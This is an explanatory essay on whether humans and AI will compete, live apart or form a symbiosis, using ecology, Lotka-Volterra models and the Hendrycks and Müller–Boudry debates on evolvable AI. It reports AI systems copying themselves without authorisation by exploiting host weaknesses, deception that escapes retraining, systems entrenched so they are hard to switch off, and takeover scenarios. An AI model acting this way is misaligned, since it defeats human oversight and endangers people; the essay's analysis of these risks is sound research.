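# Competition, separation and symbiosis between humans and AI, and the effect of cognitive integration

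## What competition, separation, symbiosis and cognitive integration mean

In the long run, humans and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could compete for the same energy, land and positions of influence, live apart with little effect on one another, or live in a close and lasting association. Writers on computing called this last relation symbiosis, a word borrowed from biology, as early as 1960. The most far-reaching arguments are about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which does not yet exist. Other parts of the subject can already be observed, since people work beside AI systems every day and some patients operate computers through electrodes in the brain.

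Cognitive integration is the degree to which a person's thinking and an AI system's processing work as one process. It ranges from occasional use of a tool to a shared mind, and it complicates competition, separation and symbiosis alike. Someone who asks a program to add up a column of figures is plainly distinct from the program, but in a shared mind it would be hard to say who was competing with whom.

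### Effect and contact

We can classify the relationship between any two parties by whether each party's presence benefits the other, harms it or has no effect, and by how closely they are in contact. Knowing one of these does not tell us the other.

Ecologists judge the effect two organisms have on each other by comparing how each fares alone with how it fares when the other is present. *Flux sampling in genome-scale metabolic modeling of microbial communities*, a study of 2,775 simulated pairs of microbes, uses the standard six classes, one for each combination of positive, negative and zero effects. For example, the relation is mutualism if both microbes grow more together than apart, and competition if both grow less.

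| One party | The other | Ecologists' name | An imagined case with humans and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Mutualism | People get useful work, and the AI system gets the power and repairs it runs on |
| + | 0 | Commensalism | A system helps its user and is no better or worse off for it |
| + | − | Parasitism | A system holds people's attention for ends that are not theirs, at their cost |
| 0 | 0 | Neutralism | Each side runs its affairs in a different place |
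| − | 0 | Amensalism | Machines take over land where people live, and the people make no difference to them |
| − | − | Competition | Both need the same electricity, and each leaves less for the other |

Symbiosis is a close and lasting association, and it may be mutualistic, commensal or parasitic. The signs of the effects, meaning who gains and who loses, are not enough to identify it. A burglar gains at a householder's expense, as a tapeworm does at its host's, but only the tapeworm has a lasting association with the one it harms. Separation is a relation in which the parties have little contact and little effect on each other, because of distance, a barrier or boundaries that both respect. Competition is a relation in which each party's use of resources or positions leaves less for the other. Competitors need no contact with each other, since two firms on different continents can bid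 up the price of the same chips.

Ecologists applying this scheme to microbes measure growth or, in the definitions in *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research*, genetic fitness. Neither suits humans and AI, so applying the scheme to them requires choosing other measures. For people, the sensible ones are survival, welfare and freedom, though one can improve while another worsens. For an AI system, one could measure its resources, its continued operation or its success at whatever it pursues. Whether today's systems have interests of their own is an open question, and a zero on the AI side often means only that nobody knows what would count as a gain.

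The baseline is also hard to define. A microbe can grow alone in a dish, but no AI system has ever existed without people, so we can only imagine how an AI would do alone. Humans have several possible baselines. A society under a generous AI ruler may do better than a society without AI but worse than one that had kept control. The effect on humans is then positive against the first baseline and negative against the second, so two writers can agree on the facts and still classify the case differently.

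Biologists also use "symbiosis" more broadly than most writers on AI do. Anton de Bary, who popularised the term in 1879, applied it to unlike organisms living together, whatever the outcome for either. Martin and Schwab (2012), in *Current Usage of Symbiosis and Associated Terminology*, found that 85 per cent of twenty textbooks, ten in general biology and ten in ecology, counted mutualism, commensalism and parasitism as symbiosis. The older habit of equating symbiosis with mutual benefit had nearly disappeared. Diller, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *A realism-based approach to an ontological representation of symbiotic interactions*, also took the broad definition to be the overwhelming consensus. When most writers on AI forecast symbiosis, they mean that both sides, or at least the humans, will benefit. The biologists' sense also includes relationships in which one side harms the other.

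Textbook definitions of symbiosis are less consistent about duration. In Martin and Schwab's survey, 70 per cent of the definitions required an "intimate" relation, and fewer than half of those also required a constant one. Requiring a lasting association is therefore a choice, and it excludes someone who asks a chatbot one question and never returns.

### Three test cases

A chess player who studies with an engine, a program that plays far better than any human, gains from it, while the engine, so far as anyone can tell, does not. This is commensalism. If we count the firm that sells the engine as the other party, the relationship is mutualism. A trainer who used to sell opening analysis may lose customers to the same program, which is competition. Tournament rules forbid players to consult engines during a game, which is a small example of separation by an agreed boundary. The same program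 therefore has different relationships with different people, and with the same person in different parts of life. Anyone making a general judgment about "humans and AI" has to specify which people and which activity it covers.

A dog gets food and shelter, and its owner gets company. Their contact is close and lasting and both benefit, so the relationship is mutualism. Yet the owner decides where the dog lives, whether it breeds and when a vet ends its life. The plus signs used to mark mutualism show that both sides benefit, but not which side has power. They can also hide substantial harm, because one side can lose in some ways and still gain overall. For this reason, *The Behavioral Cost of Care*, a study of horses in programmes that help people through contact with the animals, applies the symbiosis framework and looks at the horses' behaviour as well as the benefit to clients. The pet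 case matters here because humans might be in the dog's position relative to a superintelligence. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists human dealings with animals among the partial analogies for how a superintelligence might regard humanity.

The last case is a dam that a government builds to supply a distant city. The reservoir floods a village and the villagers lose their homes, but apart from any compensation, their presence makes almost no difference to the city. This is amensalism, with a minus for the villagers and a zero for the city. Nobody in the city needs to meet the villagers or wish them harm. Many arguments about superintelligence follow this pattern. *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers (Eden, 2016), concluded that serious accounts of the danger attribute it to indifference and reject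 the film plot of malevolent machines.

The dam also clarifies two boundaries in the scheme. The villagers and the city both had a use for the valley, so they were competing for it, and the competition looks one-sided only because the city was so much stronger. If the villagers had been able to delay the dam for twenty years, both sides would have lost something. The village was also harmed despite its distance from the city. Parties that never meet may still not be separate, because separation requires little effect as well as little contact. *The roles of amensalistic and commensalistic interactions in large ecological network stability* (Mougi, 2016) reports the argument that one-sided relations may be common in nature, and finds in mathematical models that they make whole communities more stable, though this doesn't help the species that are harmed.

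Relations also change over time. Diller and colleagues give the example of *Staphylococcus aureus*, which can live on a person as a harmless commensal and later cause an infection. They conclude that symbiosis holds between individual organisms, not between species. *A Developing Symbiosis* treats the kinds of symbiosis as regions on a continuum with two axes, the effect on the host and the effect on the microbe. A relation can move along either axis as its environment changes.

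In *The six-legged smart phone*, the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argue that the relation between people and their phones began as mutualism and became parasitic as apps came to capture attention for the benefit of technology companies. In *Smartphones*, a statement from the Australian National University, Brown says that hosts in nature limit exploitation by detecting it and responding to it. She argues that phone users do both badly, because much of the exploitation is hidden and because people have already handed over tasks such as memory and navigation. The argument is an analogy, published in a philosophy journal, and its obvious weakness is that the phone itself gains nothing. A company benefits instead, so the relation has at least three members, as does the relation between a person, an AI system and the firm that runs it.

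Handing over tasks can end in obligate dependence, where a party can no longer survive or function without its partner. Pea aphids and *Buchnera* bacteria both benefit from their relationship (+/+), but neither can survive without the other. The bacteria live inside specialised cells of the insect and make amino acids for it.

### Licklider and the idea of an interim

The psychologist Licklider (1960) brought the word "symbiosis" into computing with *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which begins with another obligate pair. The fig tree cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the "mechanically extended man", a person supplies all the initiative and the machine extends an arm or an eye, so there is only one organism. In the large semi-automatic systems of his day, operators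 were there to help the machine, mainly by doing whatever had proved infeasible to automate.

Licklider wanted a computer that could take part while a person was still working out what the question was. His evidence, which he admitted was slight, came from a log he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. In the partnership he imagined, people would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge results, and machines would do the routine work in between.

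By the sign table, this is an odd symbiosis. The fig tree and the insect both benefit, but Licklider names benefits only for people and for the quality of the joint work, and none for the computer. He took closeness and complementary abilities from biology, but not mutual gain. Much of the later writing on human and AI "symbiosis" reports how well the pair performs, which is different from how well off each member is.

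Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", called the partnership a fairly long interim, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Machines had not reached that point by 1980, but the argument does not depend on the date. If people are useful partners only because machines lack certain abilities, the mutual benefit ends when machines acquire them, even if neither side is hostile.

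### From occasional tool to merged agent

Cognitive integration ranges from the occasional tool to the merged agent. A person turns to an occasional tool for a bounded task and manages without it the rest of the time. Licklider complained of such loose coupling, in which a user formulated a problem one day, spent the next with a programmer, and a week later got the result of 47 seconds' calculation on a long sheet of paper. A constant assistant is always at hand and takes over ongoing tasks such as remembering appointments or drafting letters. Brown, in ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, attributes the phone's usefulness to the lack of friction between device and user, but adds that this also invites exploitation. The next level is the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. At the highest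 level, integration is so close that, on some accounts, the person and the AI system form one agent.

The location of the hardware is a poor guide to the degree of cognitive integration, or how much a person and a machine think together. A brain-computer interface that moves a cursor for a paralysed patient may be implanted in the skull yet take little part in the patient's thinking. A phone assistant consulted forty times a day about what to write and whom to trust may take a much larger part.

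High integration threatens the sign table because the table needs two separate parties, each with its own sign. Under the extended mind thesis, proposed by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, technology that reliably plays a role in someone's cognition is literally part of that person (Prindle Institute, 2022). Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* discusses Chalmers's example of the theft of a smartphone, which seems to be something more than theft if the phone is part of its owner's mind. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) adds that whether a device is part of the mind matters for how engineers design such devices and how the law protects them. If the phone is part of the user, the table can't class it as the user's parasite, just as it can't class the user's own memory as one.

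Brown and Brooks resist that conclusion. The education writer Downes, summarising their academic paper, quotes their point that a phone's activity partly reflects the goals of the companies behind it. This suggests a workable test. Two parties remain separate as long as something can be good for one and bad for the other. If a firm can change an assistant's recommendations overnight with a software update, someone other than the user has control over the assistant, however smoothly the user and assistant work together. Good alignment, meaning a close match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value, would make such conflicts rarer and the boundary harder to notice, but would not remove the boundary.

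Competition, separation and symbiosis are relationships between two parties. A person using a pocket calculator is the only party, because the calculator pursues nothing. There is also only one party when a person and an AI system are so integrated that they can't be distinguished. The three terms best describe the cases in between, where the system pursues something and the person is still distinguishable from it.

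### Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive, one of which was integration. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biology might improve the natural human intellect. This last route is a form of cognitive enhancement, which means raising a person's mental abilities above their ordinary level, with or without AI. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

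The routes differ in how many separate parties they produce. Awakened computers would be separate from humanity, so all the relations in the table are possible. Intimate interfaces would produce a superhuman being that includes a human. An awakened network would absorb many people at once, and enhanced biology involves no machine partner. Vinge grouped the network and interface routes as intelligence amplification and thought them probably easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. His research suggestions included letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments.

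Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer than building AI, but he became unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that it creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that humans evolved as rivals over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one that grew out of a human. Two decades later, Eden found that the public debate kept confusing the AI scenario, usually portrayed as a catastrophe, with the amplification scenario, usually portrayed as a triumph. The two scenarios are distinct, but Vinge's doubts suggest that these portrayals are too simple, because amplification could shift the competition from humans against machines to amplified humans against everyone else.

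Vinge also saw that such minds might copy and merge pieces of themselves. He tentatively suggested that rules might one day distinguish self from other by the bandwidth of the connection, which would make being one agent a matter of degree. This rule and the test of conflicting interests can give different results. A system with a very fast link to someone's brain and a purpose that harms that person would count as part of the person under the bandwidth rule, but as a parasite under the test of interests.

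### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark drew up the best-known list of outcomes in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it for the Future of Life Institute. Some scenarios include cyborgs, who combine human and machine parts, and uploads, who are people living on as whole brain emulations, or computer models detailed enough to reproduce how a particular brain works.

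| Scenario | What happens | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Separation by respected boundaries |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist without property, on a guaranteed income | Mutualism, with no superintelligence among the residents |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules that most people welcome | Symbiosis; humans gain, the AI's gain is unstated |
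| Protector god | A hidden AI raises human happiness and preserves the feeling of control | Commensalism |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only as far as it must to prevent another | Close to separation |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces | Parasitism by humans, if the AI has interests |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | Symbiosis in which humans lose |
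| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources | Competition or amensalism, to the end |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | Replacement; the sign depends on the measure |
| 1984 | A surveillance state bans certain AI research | No superintelligent party |
| Reversion | Society goes back to a pre-technological life | No superintelligent party |
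| Self-destruction | Humanity drives itself extinct by other means | No superintelligent party |

Some of these placements are open to argument. The libertarian utopia counts as separation because property lines divide the book's world into zones, but a resident who trades across them every day is hardly separate. The conquerors scenario combines two motives that the scheme keeps apart. An AI that removes humans as a threat is competing with them, while one that removes them as a nuisance is closer to the dam builder. Descendants is the hardest to place, because humans lose if the measure is survival, yet they regard their successors as parents regard a gifted child. Cyborgs appear in three of the twelve scenarios, so some people can be highly integrated with AI while the rest live apart from it or in mutual benefit with it.

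*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) sorts outcomes by how far machine abilities grow and whether a single system can gain a decisive advantage. In one of its four scenarios, no system gains such an advantage, and many autonomous agents come to depend on one another and on human society. Nobody can switch off this "AI ecosystem" because, as with the internet or the power grid, too much human activity relies on it. Takahashi allows that the agents might be less intelligent than people. If so, a society could become obligately dependent on AI without superintelligence.

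## Competition for resources and survival

In Tegmark's conquerors scenario, an AI deliberately gets rid of humans. A rival can also eliminate a population without attacking it, by taking too much of what that population lives on. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, or Gause's rule. It holds that each niche, a way of living off particular resources under particular conditions, supports only one species in the long run. Badali and Zilman (2019) note that biologists still disagree about exactly how to define a niche.

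Humans and AI systems need some of the same resources. Both need energy and land, but only humans need food. This partial overlap can still be enough for one to push the other out, depending on how much each uses. The standard mathematical model of competition shows when this happens.

### The Lotka-Volterra model

The Lotka-Volterra model describes two populations that hold each other back. For the first population, the equation is:

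dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

Let population 1 be humans and population 2 be AI systems. The symbols then mean the following:

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations. Ecologists usually count individuals, but one program can run as a thousand copies, so here N is the amount of resources each side has in use, in a common unit such as energy.
- dN₁/dt is the rate at which human resource use changes over time, t.
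- r₁ is the rate at which human use grows when resources are plentiful.
- K₁ is the human carrying capacity, the level at which human use would settle if there were no AI.
- a₁₂ is the competition coefficient, the effect that one unit of AI use has on human growth, compared with one unit of human use. At 1, a unit in use by AI holds humans back as much as a unit they use themselves. At 0, it has no effect on them.

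Badali and Zilman treat the coefficient as a measure of niche overlap, or how much two populations draw on the same resources. A matching equation describes the AI population with the parameters r₂, K₂ and a₂₁, where a₂₁ is the effect of humans on AI.

To see whether humans survive, suppose that AI has grown to its full capacity, K₂, and that very little human use remains. AI then takes up a₁₂K₂ of the human capacity. Humans can recover if this is less than K₁, that is, if a₁₂ is below K₁/K₂. By the same reasoning, AI can recover from near zero if a₂₁ is below K₂/K₁. When both conditions hold, the two populations coexist stably, and human use settles at (K₁ − a₁₂K₂)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁). If only one condition holds, the side that can't recover disappears. If neither holds, one side disappears, and which one depends partly on the starting amounts.

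For a worked example, let human capacity be 100 and AI capacity 300, and let the two coefficients be equal.

| Coefficient | Human use settles at | AI use settles at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 300 | Humans disappear |
| 0.2 | about 42 | about 292 | Both survive, with humans much reduced |
| 0 | 100 | 300 | Neither affects the other |
| −0.2 | about 167 | about 333 | Both gain |

With a coefficient of 0.5, a unit of AI use takes up half as much human capacity as a unit of human use. The 300 units of AI use therefore take up 150 units of human capacity, more than the 100 that humans have. With a coefficient of 0.2, humans lose more than half of what they would have had alone, while AI loses less than 3 per cent. The coefficients are the same in both directions, so this imbalance comes entirely from the difference in size. A negative coefficient represents mutualism, in which each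 side adds to what the other can use.

If the coefficient stays at 0.5 and only the AI capacity grows, the human population shrinks. At an AI capacity of 100, the two sides are equal and each settles at about 67. At 150, humans settle at about 33. At 200 they fall to zero, and at 300 the AI population is far too large for humans to recover. The AI systems do not become more hostile as capacity grows, and each unit of AI has the same effect on humans. Peaceful coexistence with a small AI population is therefore weak evidence about coexistence with a large one.

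The growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect how quickly the populations change, but they don't appear in either condition for coexistence. In the case with a coefficient of 0.5, once AI is at full capacity and human use is small, human use shrinks at a rate of r₁/2. If r₁ were 1 per cent a year, human use would halve roughly every 140 years, so exclusion could be too slow for any generation to see a catastrophe.

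Badali and Zilman also studied populations whose births and deaths are partly random. Chance can then wipe out a population that would otherwise have survived. When two equally strong populations partly overlap, the average time until one dies out grows exponentially with population size, so large populations are practically safe. When they overlap completely, they have no stable balance to return to, and one drifts to extinction much sooner.

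### Intentions, law, design and new resources

The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the coefficients for humans and advanced AI. The model also leaves out several factors that would matter.

The equations leave out intentions. People who saw their resources shrinking would respond, and an AI system might attack humans instead of merely outgrowing them. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (Affili, 2021) adds attacks by one population on the other to a Lotka-Volterra model. Only one population survives in this version, whereas the plain model allows both to coexist. The attacker can't always win, because the outcome depends on the starting sizes of the two populations and on how the attacker varies its aggression.

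The model does not include laws either. In its equations, if the coefficient is positive, AI growth always reduces the room left for humans. A law that reserved farmland and a share of the electricity supply for people would cap that loss, however large the AI population became. But someone would have to enforce the law, and people who had lost their wages and political influence might be unable to.

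Unlike a bacterium's diet, an AI system's use of resources depends on engineers, who choose what it runs on, where its power comes from and how many copies to run. The coefficients and the AI capacity are therefore partly human decisions. Both capacities can also rise. If AI helped people build cheaper solar panels or grow more food per hectare, human capacity would go up, and the benefit might outweigh what the machines consumed.

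### How much electricity AI uses now

Electricity is the clearest example of a resource that both humans and AI need. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3 per cent of the total. These figures include data centres that handle email, video and banking, so AI accounts for only part of them.

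For electricity, the competition coefficient could be close to 1, since a kilowatt-hour that goes to a data centre can't also heat a house. But data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity supply in 2024. Counting all of that as a loss to everyone else overstates the competition, because people run data centres for their own purposes and can build more power stations. The global figure may understate the effect on households near a cluster of data centres, which uses a far larger share of the local supply.

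These amounts are far too small to exclude anyone, and they result from people's decisions about how much computing to buy. A forecast of serious competition therefore needs a reason why AI's use of resources would keep growing after it stopped serving human purposes.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, offers such a reason in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that rivalry between companies and between states will gradually take the decision away from humans. His two main premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

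Hendrycks supports the premise about AI development with three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, retention and differential fitness. A population that meets all three evolves by natural selection, whether or not its members are alive.

Variation means that members of the population differ. Hendrycks expects many AI agents because armies, companies and private users will adapt systems to their different goals. One company might instruct its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous company might instruct its agent to avoid getting caught breaking it. This condition would fail if a single system took control before it had rivals. It would also be in doubt if one trustworthy laboratory supplied the whole world, which Hendrycks considers highly improbable.

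Retention means that each generation resembles the one before. Developers copy systems, modify them and imitate their competitors. Even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked last time.

Differential fitness means that some variants spread faster than others. A system can spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful. Hendrycks also imagines two systems, one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be disruptive. The second is more likely to stay in use, whether or not it is better at its job.

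These conditions alone don't imply selfishness. Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it helps its bearer's information to spread, often at the expense of others, even without selfish intent. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and such killings account for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Similarly, an AI agent that will break the law when it can get away with it has all the options of a law-abiding agent and more, so it will tend to earn more for its owner, and other companies will copy it. Altruism evolves in nature, for instance between relatives or animals that can return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would make highly advanced AI systems altruistic towards humans.

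Hendrycks expects humans to lose a contest with such systems. Computer processors operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so one second might give an AI system the equivalent of 11 days of human thought. Many generations of AI could also follow one another within minutes, while a human generation takes decades. The comparison of thinking speeds is crude, because a single thought may take a computer a vast number of operations. In the Lotka-Volterra model, growing faster is also not enough to exclude a competitor.

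Variation, retention and differential fitness are plausible for AI, but these conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own examples include web browsers. Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out because users rewarded programs that worked well, so selection benefited the users. The argument therefore depends on whether the market for AI will reward traits that harm people.

As evidence that it will, Hendrycks describes how competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are harder to understand and sometimes acquire unexpected abilities. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish.

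### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the evolutionary argument further. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems need not be as intelligent as humans. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates far more intelligent animals.

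The paper distinguishes two ways AI might evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best become common. According to the paper, the ecosystem scenario is much more dangerous.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, with no goal set by a human. Some became parasites that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded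 them. These results show that selfish behaviour can evolve in software without anyone programming it. But Tierra's environment rewarded only copying, which is not true of the environment AI products operate in today.

AI could also evolve faster than living things. Animals can't genetically pass on what they learn, but developers can write an AI system's learned improvements into its successors. They can also merge two models or borrow useful code from an unrelated program. An AI system that wrote its own successors could do the same, without waiting for useful mutations to arise by chance.

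The kind of evolution in the breeder scenario is already an ordinary engineering method. Researchers have used it since the 1960s to improve programs, and more recently to improve the instructions they give to language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which is close to the boundary of this scenario, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. This is still breeding because, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants.

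According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper acknowledges that AI systems still need people to maintain them and that developers restrict how far systems can evolve after release. The paper also states that no known agent could fully replicate itself. About ten weeks later, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cited experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which they copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They agree that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but argue that the behaviour makes the ecosystem scenario possible. An independent population would need more than the ability to copy itself, however, because each copy still depends on people to supply electricity and replace broken parts.

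It is also unclear when breeding would turn into an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) say that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on the distinction. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve.

### Whether developers can breed safe AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks with a comparison to domestic animals. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but describe these as minimal and argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical biological evolution, changes are small, offspring inherit from a few parents and nobody plans the result. AI developers make large changes, borrow ideas from across the industry and have some idea of what a change will do. The more that planning guides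 the process, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that blind selection produces. Even ruthless competition between companies could favour obedient systems, if customers want obedience.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply that breeders selected animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help an animal to escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans keep control of animals largely because humans have more of it. Boudry answers that programmers have made chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. This counts against the view that any increase in ability brings a desire for power, but it is less reassuring about general-purpose agents. A chess program only chooses moves on a board, whereas a general agent may be able to reason about the people who can switch it off.

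Breeding can also go wrong because developers can't test for everything. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour are poor at revealing rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Customers who then give the system a million tasks a day should expect about one disaster a day.

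Deception makes testing harder still. Boudry argues that laboratories retrain models that appear to deceive people, so deception reduces a model's chances of spreading. But laboratories can only retrain against deception they notice, so any models that deceive people undetected stay in use. The HUN-REN statement argues more generally that imperfect attempts to control reproduction select most strongly for whatever escapes control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

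Another dispute is about who the breeders are. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and modify it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like an ecosystem than a farm, because hobbyists, online platforms and criminals all select for different things. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of uncoordinated breeders, whose varied tastes pulled the breeds in many directions. If criminals breed AI systems for cyberattacks, the harm comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution. This distinction makes little difference to the victims, but it helps in deciding how to prevent the harm, since police can arrest criminals.

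Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

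A competitor loses nothing when its rival disappears and gains the resources the rival was using, whereas a parasite that kills every host, or a predator that eats all its prey, loses what it lives on. The comparison with parasites and predators therefore doesn't fit competition very well. AI systems that still needed people to maintain them would be more like parasites, but that dependence would protect people only until machines could maintain themselves.

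Boudry acknowledges one important exception: humans drove several large animal species to extinction. He argues that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas humans would have obedient AI systems to help them fight feral ones. This is a reasonable hope, but it assumes that breeding keeps those systems obedient even though it has failed with others, and that they are powerful enough to win.

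Both sides want to prevent AI systems from replicating in the wild, and Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents should probably be banned. They disagree mainly about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good argument for inexpensive safeguards, but it is not evidence of how soon an ecosystem of AI systems might appear.

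### Whether copies of AI compete with humans

Even if AI systems evolve and multiply, they may compete mainly with one another, as Chrome did with other browsers. Boudry's example is poodles, which spread because people liked fluffy dogs. It would be odd to call their success a victory over humans. An AI system that spreads because people find it helpful could likewise have a competition coefficient of zero or below.

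Farm animals partly support this objection. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals on Earth. Cattle became numerous because they were useful to people, and the two populations grew together. Wild mammals make up the rest, and people have turned much of their habitat into pasture. If AI systems multiplied in the same way, they might benefit their owners while taking resources from other people and displacing them.

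Hendrycks thinks that humans already compete with AI systems, because companies choose between them when deciding who should do a job. He sees automation as a sign that selection is favouring the AI. But a person who loses a job does not necessarily lose the means to live, since they may find other work, own shares in the company or receive support from the state.

The HUN-REN statement argues that AI systems and humans share resources, so an AI system that replicates efficiently will "sooner or later" divert resources that people need to live. This follows only if AI capacity keeps growing. In the worked example with a coefficient of 0.5, humans survive as long as AI capacity stays below 200. A legal limit, a shortage of chips or a lack of demand for more AI could keep it there. The number of running copies matters more than the total number, because a running copy constantly uses electricity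 and hardware, while a stored copy uses almost nothing.

### Resources that only AI can use

AI systems might also expand by using resources of no use to people. Machines don't need food or breathable air, so they could in principle collect sunlight in space or work in places where people can't live.

The Lotka-Volterra model shows when this would help. Human survival depends on the product a₁₂K₂, which is how much of the human capacity a full-grown AI population takes up. Suppose that AI capacity is 100 and the coefficient is 0.5, making the product 50. If AI gains another 200 units from sources that people never use, its capacity rises to 300, but the average coefficient falls to about 0.17, the product stays at 50, and humans survive. If the extra 200 units draw on shared resources as heavily as before, the product rises to 150 and humans disappear. The full-grown AI population is the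 same size in both cases, so we can't judge the danger to humans from its size alone.

Using separate resources would not guarantee safety, because waste can do as much damage as consumption. When cyanobacteria began releasing oxygen through photosynthesis, they made much of the planet hostile to organisms that had lived without it. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use this case to show that a successful population can cause a catastrophe without intending to. Large numbers of machines on Earth could similarly harm people through heat or pollution, even if they took nothing that people wanted.

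The order in which AI used resources would matter too. Power stations, land and factories are already available, while solar collectors in space would first have to be built and launched. An AI population that took the resources easiest to obtain would compete with humans at the start of its expansion, when the alternatives were still hard to obtain. Those alternatives would protect people only if something limited the AI population's use of shared resources until it could switch.

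## Trade and bargaining between humans and AI systems

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, neither population can offer the other a reason to take less, but people with opposed interests often reach agreements that benefit both. A buyer and a seller want different prices, but both may prefer a sale to no sale, and most disputes between states never lead to war. An agreement can be better than conflict for both sides if it lets each get something more easily than it could alone, or if it spares them the damage of a fight. Each side also has to trust the other to keep the agreement.

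A deal between humans and much more capable AI systems can leave both sides better off than no deal and still give humans too little to live on.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

A worker who is worse than an AI system at every task may still have something to sell, because of what economists call comparative advantage. It makes sense to buy a service from whoever gives up the least to provide it, even if someone else could do it faster. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

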